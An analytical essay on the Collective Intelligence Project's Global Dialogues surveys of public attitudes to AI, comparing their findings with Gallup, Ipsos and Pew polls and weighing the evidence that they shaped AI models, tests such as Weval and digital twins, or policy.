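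CIP contrasts this protectiveness with attitudes to older people. It reports that about 90% worry about children's emotional dependence, but only 12.6% see net risks in AI companionship for the elderly. Nearly a third said it depends on the individual. The comparison is unfair because the first question was about a particular harm, while the second was about whether all the risks for a lonely older person outweigh the benefits. Many people might worry about dependence in old age and still think the company was worth it.

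The Index also describes a "Parent Paradox" in which 54.5% of parents use AI companions themselves, compared with 42.2% of people without children. Parents and non-parents probably also differ in age and country, so parenthood may not be the cause of this difference.

### Work and wealth

In GD8, 72% of participants said AI had noticeably or profoundly improved their daily lives, and 60% expected it to reduce the availability of good jobs over the next decade. Four in ten expected to lose their own job to automation in that time. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that, when asked to choose, 52% preferred guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred guaranteed incomes.

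CIP's heading for this result is "The world wants work, not a basic income", but the jobs in the question had shorter hours and better conditions. Few people have a job like that. Only 26.6% said their current job met their own definition of a good one, although 66.8% said it made a meaningful contribution to the world. Some of the 52% who chose the jobs may have done so for the shorter hours. A fairer test would ask people to choose between an ordinary job and a basic income of a stated size.

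In this round, people's answers about how to share AI's gains seemed to conflict. For their community, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. But when CIP asked how a global AI fund should deliver resources, 67% chose cash sent directly to people, and only 9% chose government grants or better public services. CIP suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to deliver them. Other answers support this: 56% distrust their government to do what is right, and corruption was the most common concern about an AI wealth fund, named by 48.7%.

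Distrust probably explains part of the gap, but the questions differ enough to produce a gap even without distrust. The first is about a community, where it is easy to picture a new clinic or a free bus. The second is about a global fund, which has no clinics or buses, so sending money is the obvious thing for it to do. The services option also changed between the questions. CIP describes it in the first as free healthcare, education, transport and housing, but the second combined better public services with government grants, so someone who wanted a free clinic might not have recognised it there.

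CIP's explanation also can't account for everyone who chose cash. If 67% chose cash and 56% distrust their government, at least 11% of participants chose cash without actively distrusting their government, and the true share could be much higher. If distrust is the main cause, people who distrust their government should switch from services to cash far more often than people who trust it. CIP could check this in its existing data. Better still, it could repeat the question with identical options, telling half the participants that the fund is global and half that it is national.

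When asked to pick from a list the best reason for sharing AI's benefits, 46% of participants chose that AI builds on shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for the use of their personal data without consent. CIP concludes that the case for paying people for their data has "limited resonance", but someone who chose shared knowledge may well think people deserve payment for their data too. Compensation for lost jobs was the top reason in the Middle East and North Africa, at 50%, and narrowly the top reason in Europe.

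### How does the mood compare with other surveys?

Readers can check the general mood against three larger survey programmes. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries through its 2026 World Poll. Diego-Rosell reported results from the first 37 countries in September in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026). The other two are Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) and the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 2025.

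| Survey | Countries | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD8 | 64 | AI's effect on daily life so far | 72% say it has improved their lives |
| Gallup, 2026 | 37 | Feelings about AI | More positive than negative in 34 countries |
| Ipsos, 2026 | 32 | Excitement and nervousness about AI | Nearly equal |
| Pew, 2025 | 25 | Increased use of AI in daily life | Median of 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% equally both |

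Gallup and Pew seem to contradict each other, but sampling is unlikely to be the main reason, since Pew used nationally representative samples and Gallup also set out to measure whole populations. Pew asked about the *increased* use of AI, which prompts people to think about where it is heading, and offered a middle answer that 42% chose. The countries and years also differ. The Dialogues' 72% refers to benefits people have already had, so the same person could easily give a positive answer in GD8 and a worried one to Pew.

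Wording explains less of the gap with Ipsos. On average, 54% of Ipsos's respondents said that products and services using AI had already changed their lives. Fewer people should say that AI has improved their lives than that it has changed them, yet 72% of GD8's participants said it had improved theirs. The surveys covered different countries, but GD8's higher figure looks like the effect of surveying people who spend a lot of time online.

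*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that a median of 81% of people in the countries Gallup surveyed were aware of AI tools, while 98% of GD8's participants encounter AI every week. Gallup also found that people who use AI more tend to trust it more and feel better about it. Gallup cannot tell whether use builds trust or trust leads to use, but in either case a sample with too many heavy users will overstate trust. Gallup's trust question can't replace CIP's because it covers only whether AI gives accurate information.

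The surveys agree most about jobs. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that roughly six in ten adults across 29 countries worried in 2024 that AI would take over many jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports the same pessimism in Pew's newer survey of 37 countries. GD8's participants are therefore not unusual in expecting fewer good jobs, though they are unusually keen on AI.

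Global Dialogues participants may trust their governments less than most people do. In GD8, 27% trusted their government to do what is right, and CIP reports that Asian participants in GD6 had less confidence in government than in AI companies. Pew found that most people trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, including 89% in India and 74% in Indonesia. Regulating AI is a narrower task, and people can trust a government to do it without trusting that government to do what is right in general. But CIP cites general distrust to argue that governments will struggle to manage AI, and Pew's question is more directly relevant to that claim.

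The broad regional pattern is better supported. Lippert found more concern in high-income countries, Ipsos found more nervousness in Europe and North America, and Gallup describes a "Worried West". Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 25 of Gallup's 37 countries, most adults who are aware of AI expect it to improve their daily lives. These results make the optimism of GD8's participants in Sub-Saharan Africa easier to believe, though the 80% figure may still be too high.

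However, region is a poor guide to what any one person thinks about AI. Bautista and colleagues found that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes to job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery, and the rest comes from disagreement among people in the same country.

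## Have the Dialogues changed AI models or policy?

People who build and regulate AI have seen the Global Dialogues' results, but it is much harder to find a model or rule that changed because of them. "Influence" here can mean that CIP shares its results with an organisation, that the organisation's staff discuss them, that someone uses them to test an AI model, or that a company or government changes a model or rule and documents that the results were a reason. The last is the most valuable and the easiest for outsiders to check. A claim of influence is more convincing when it comes from the organisation that made the change, because CIP, like any nonprofit, has an interest in showing its funders that its work matters.

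| Claimed effect | How far the evidence goes | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public built games, papers and benchmarks from the data | Shared, with some prototype tests | CIP and OpenAI |
| GD6 informed a forum of AI companies | Discussed | CIP |
| Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the UK and US AI safety institutes used the findings | Discussed; CIP names no test | CIP |
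| Governments put findings into reports and procurement plans | CIP names no document | CIP |
| Participants' answers serve to judge AI "digital twins" | Used in a test | CIP |

### The organisations CIP names

In its review of 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and the British and American institutes used insights from the Dialogues to "stress-test assumptions and shape evaluation agendas". It adds that governments in Asia, Europe and Africa drew on the findings in advisory reports and procurement planning. These claims may well be true, but they are vague. Shaping an evaluation agenda could mean that an institute built a whole set of tests around the Dialogues, or that an official read that people trust chatbots more than the companies behind them and added a line to a list of things to test.

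CIP has contacts in these places. Siddarth used to lead work on AI and democracy at the UK's AI Safety Institute, according to the event introduction in OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* (2025). CIP also lists a joint study with the institute, which found that people gain as much political knowledge from talking to an AI as from searching the internet themselves. Given these connections, someone at the institute has probably seen the Dialogues, but the joint study was a separate project.

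Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister until 2024 and announced the Dialogues in Paris, made the most specific claim about Taiwan. Tang told the OpenAI event that Taiwan uses the same method to ask people how AI should behave in particular situations, turns their answers into principles, and uses those principles to fine-tune open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Fine-tuning would change those models, but the principles came from Taiwan's own consultations, so Tang's account is evidence that the method can work, not that the Dialogues' findings changed anything.

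### The Industry-Wide Forum

GD6, the round on AI agents, has the best-documented link to companies. CIP developed it alongside the Industry-Wide Forum, in which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and six companies (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) consult the public about agents. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the round as exploring how far people would trust agents and what they would trade for convenience. CIP later wrote that the findings "are informing" the Forum.

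In November 2025, the Forum's 503 participants, from the United States and India, received briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups online. This format is much closer to a citizens' assembly than a Dialogue is. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names CIP among the organisations that checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. This confirms that CIP was involved, but the article does not mention GD6. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* mentions neither CIP nor the Dialogues.

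The Forum's participants reached conclusions similar to GD6's. They liked agents for low-risk tasks, were wary of them in medicine and finance, and became more open to those uses if the agent needed their approval before finalising anything. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred one that asks about their cultural norms to one that guesses them from location or language. This agreement makes GD6's results more credible, since Stanford describes its samples as nationally representative. It is weak evidence of GD6's influence, though, because anyone designing a forum on agents would probably have asked about approval without GD6.

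Neither Stanford nor Meta reports that a company changed an agent as a result of the Forum. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the participants' views underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already Cohere's "key focus areas". Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, praised the Forum as a model for collaboration. A company has little reason to change priorities the public agrees with, so its response to a finding it disliked would be a better test of the Forum's influence. Stanford has announced a second Forum for 2026 with more companies.

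### The Challenge and the press

More than 500 people from 30 countries took part in the Global Dialogues Challenge, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. The overall winner, Saranyan Vigraham, turned the data into a detective game in which children find out why cultures see AI differently. Kashish Kalra won the storytelling prize for an exploration of how people want AI to feel, and Megha Goel won the creativity prize for a tool that uses AI to write poems around untranslatable words. Ganesh Gopalkrishna Hegde's atlas of attitudes to AI won the applicability prize.

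Two of the honourable mentions were closer to something a lab could use. Aryan Goenka and Alice Benoit wrote a benchmark that measures how closely AI models' views of AI threats match people's concerns, and Mark Schutera built an assistant that turns values found in the data into guardrails for language models. These prototypes will affect commercial models only if developers adopt them.

OpenAI hosted the announcement of the winners on its Forum, a community for outside experts. The judges were Tang, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig, and Nabiha Syed, who runs the Mozilla Foundation. They discussed findings including the consciousness question and the gap between trust in chatbots and trust in their makers, so at least some OpenAI staff know the data. The recording's page shows 485 views. Syed suggested that the project still needed stories of policymakers who looked at the results and noticed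 a concern they had not prioritised.

Press coverage is further evidence of the Dialogues' reach. CIP's review says that Time featured the research and that the New York Times ran an opinion piece using it. Eric Schmidt, who had helped Tang present the Dialogues at the Paris summit, co-wrote the piece, so it was not an independent assessment. The piece also repeated CIP's overstatement about AI and elected representatives, so policymakers who learned about the Dialogues from it would have read one of their least reliable claims.

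### From answers to tests

CIP's main plan for having more influence is Weval, an open platform for testing AI models. Weval runs tests from files called blueprints, which it stores in a public repository and can rerun automatically. Here is how a finding from GD6 could become a test:

1. CIP starts with a result, such as the roughly eight in ten participants who wanted agents to ask permission in high-stakes settings.
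2. Someone writes prompts that put a model in that position, for example by asking it to pay a landlord from a nearly empty account.
3. The same person writes criteria for a good response: the model should state the amount and ask for confirmation before sending the money.
4. Weval gives the prompts to several models and scores their responses. Weval can use another AI model as a judge, measure how similar a response is in meaning to a reference answer, or search for particular patterns of words.

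The person who writes the test has a lot of discretion in the middle two steps. People who want to approve a rent payment may not want to approve a bus fare, and GD6 doesn't show where their threshold is. The scoring can also go wrong. CIP found in its own research that individual AI judges are fragile and prone to bias, and recommended checking them against evidence and using several different ones. A developer could therefore fail a test because of the judge, even if the criteria reflect what the public wants.

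The Collective Intelligence Project has said it is building a set of tests like this, the Representative Agent Evaluation Framework, to examine how agents balance permission with speed and oversight with automation. But Weval's best-developed tests come from other consultations. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for a test of political bias. In Sri Lanka, local groups checked what chatbots told voters before the 2025 local elections and found that most gave generic, irrelevant answers. In India, 20 medical professionals reviewed questions for a test on maternal and reproductive health in three languages.

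CIP says that Weval's tests influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning in 2025, though it does not name the models. Even if it did, this would mostly be evidence for consultations such as the one with Indian doctors, rather than for the Dialogues. A test written with those doctors can be excellent whether or not the Dialogues' survey of 1,000 people represents the world.

### Can an AI model stand in for a group of people?

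CIP has gone further with digital twins, AI models that predict or stand in for the answers of a person or group. Agnew describes the Dialogues' data as "ground truth for model evaluations", meaning that participants' real answers count as the correct ones. CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* gives a model a description of a group, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and some of the group's real answers. In CIP's example, 70% find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and 40% are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model must then predict what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a new question, such as how acceptable emotional bonds with chatbots are.

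Predicting percentages is harder than predicting the most popular answer, and it takes minorities into account. CIP's introduction does not give a formula for comparing the prediction with the real answers. One common choice, which *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses for a similar purpose, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(p<sub>k</sub>/m<sub>k</sub>) + ½ Σ q<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(q<sub>k</sub>/m<sub>k</sub>)

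Here p<sub>k</sub> is the real share choosing answer *k*, q<sub>k</sub> is the predicted share, and m<sub>k</sub> is the average of the two. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means the two distributions do not overlap. Suppose 50% of a group say "acceptable", 20% "neutral" and 30% "unacceptable". A model that predicts 40%, 30% and 30% scores about 0.01. A model that predicts 100% "acceptable" scores about 0.31, even though both predictions rank the most popular answer first.

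CIP wants to measure whether models are accurate, whether they improve when they learn more about a group, and whether they do equally well for different populations. Its introduction to the framework describes a pilot and a future leaderboard but gives no model scores. Evan Hadfield was due to present the framework to survey researchers in a February 2026 webinar, according to WAPOR's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*. This is the clearest use of Dialogue data in a test so far, although the user is CIP itself.

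A model could score quite well by ignoring the group description and always predicting the worldwide answer, because people within a country disagree with one another far more than countries differ on average. CIP should publish the score of that simple prediction next to each model's, since only an improvement over it would show that the model can infer some of a group's views from the group's other views.

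Some groups would also be too small to test a model reliably. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a round of 1,000 people that matched that population would include about 40 Americans, of whom perhaps five would be urban women aged 18 to 25. If one of those five changed her answer, the "correct" result would shift by 20 percentage points, so even a perfect model would often look wrong. Pooling rounds would help with questions that CIP repeats, but it would not fix the bias towards people who take online surveys, so a model could score well by imitating Prolific's users. Because the data are public, developers could also have trained a model on the answers it is supposed to predict. Questions from a new, unpublished round would therefore be the fairest test.

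The largest gap is between groups and individuals. CIP says the framework can help users trust a model as a proxy for their interests. But if 60% of a group want an agent to ask before spending money, a model can predict that share perfectly and still misrepresent anyone in the other 40% when it acts for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) cites CIP's framework among efforts to evaluate digital twins, and objects that simulations of a population cannot represent any specific person. The people being simulated also have no way to see or correct what a model says for them.

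Low and colleagues built a platform to try to fix this. An AI agent interviews each user, joins discussions on the user's behalf, and lets the user edit what it said. The agents' opinions were more alike when they acted on their own (average similarity 0.745) than when they had first interviewed their users about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents gave on their own began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that when models lack information about a person, they fill the gaps with default opinions.

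*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also found that digital twins performed weakly across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The problems included stereotyping and too little variation between individuals. A government that replaced a consultation with digital twins would risk underestimating how much people's views differ, even if the twins scored well on CIP's test.

### Two clearer cases

Without a written record, it is easy to credit a conversation with influence it may not have had. At the OpenAI event, Tang recalled a participant in an early conversation run by CIP and OpenAI who was hurt that ChatGPT had promised to remember something and forgotten it the next day. OpenAI later added a memory feature to ChatGPT. The complaint may have helped, but many users must have noticed the same problem, and Tang pointed out that the change came months or years after the conversation.

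The 2023 alignment assembly with Anthropic had a clearer effect. Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles, which Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* calls a constitution, so public input helped shape a model, at least in an experiment. This shows that CIP can influence a model when a lab is willing, but it isn't evidence that the Dialogues have done so.

OpenAI's work on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, is the best example of public input leading to a rule change. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible responses to each and explaining their choices. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how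 well the Spec matches participants' views because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model's earlier training on human preferences could have led it to agree with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

OpenAI's researchers and an AI model used the disagreements to propose changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. OpenAI said it would include the changes it adopted in the next release of the Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and it put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

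This is far more informative than a statement that findings shaped an agenda. OpenAI released the participants' responses, reported what it did with their preferences, and publishes the Spec itself, so outsiders can look for the change. They need to compare versions because OpenAI has since revised the Spec, most recently in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. But the example of an adopted change was a clarification. When participants wanted substantially looser rules, OpenAI refused or waited. OpenAI may have been right, since participants judged single responses without considering mass political persuasion, but it never asked them whether the final wording matched what they wanted.

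The Dialogues don't seem to have been the source of OpenAI's collective alignment work. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company was already running pilot studies with about 1,000 people in February 2025, the month the Dialogues launched publicly. CIP may have influenced the work indirectly. Siddarth says OpenAI was CIP's first partner in gathering public input on models, and that Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI was involved. Eloundou became one of the four core contributors to the collective alignment work. Quite possibly, CIP's biggest effect on OpenAI was showing its researchers how to consult the public, which a search for the effects of particular findings would miss.

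### Consultation without power

A company can consult the public, adopt only the suggestions it likes, and still tell regulators that it listened. The consultation then gives the company legitimacy without giving the public any power. This concern extends well beyond CIP. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purposes and outcomes of consultations that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned themselves. CIP is more independent than a contractor, but its review lists Google's charitable arm as a funder and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research as partners. When CIP announced its work with the Industry-Wide Forum, one reader commented that users already distrust the companies involved.

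The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) can reasonably answer that nobody changes how AI companies behave without dealing with them. Its safeguard is the promise that committed audiences make. CIP invites organisations to make this promise for the Dialogues too, but its examples come from the earlier assemblies. The promise is also weak, because a company could keep it by reading every result and rejecting them all. CIP should also ask companies to name the decision at stake before the round begins, then publish a response to each main finding and give reasons for any they reject. OpenAI came fairly close to doing this in 2025 without a Dialogue.

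Charlebois, the reader who objected to CIP's control over the agenda, also complained that the Dialogues focus on talk and offer little path to collective action. Weval is CIP's best answer because outsiders can use it to test a publicly available model without its developer's cooperation. A ministry choosing a chatbot could require a minimum score, and a developer that ignored the public would then lose the sale. This works only if the ministry cares about the score and the test measures what people asked for.

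By 2027, CIP wants several governments and AI labs to use the Dialogues and Weval routinely, with public input shaping the tests and test results informing decisions about releasing, buying and overseeing models. Much of what this requires already exists. CIP continues to run rounds of the Dialogues, Weval can run tests, and the digital twin framework connects the two. It is harder to get a lab or government to let a result affect its decision. CIP's review describes this as an aim and gives no example of a Dialogue finding that changed a release or purchase.
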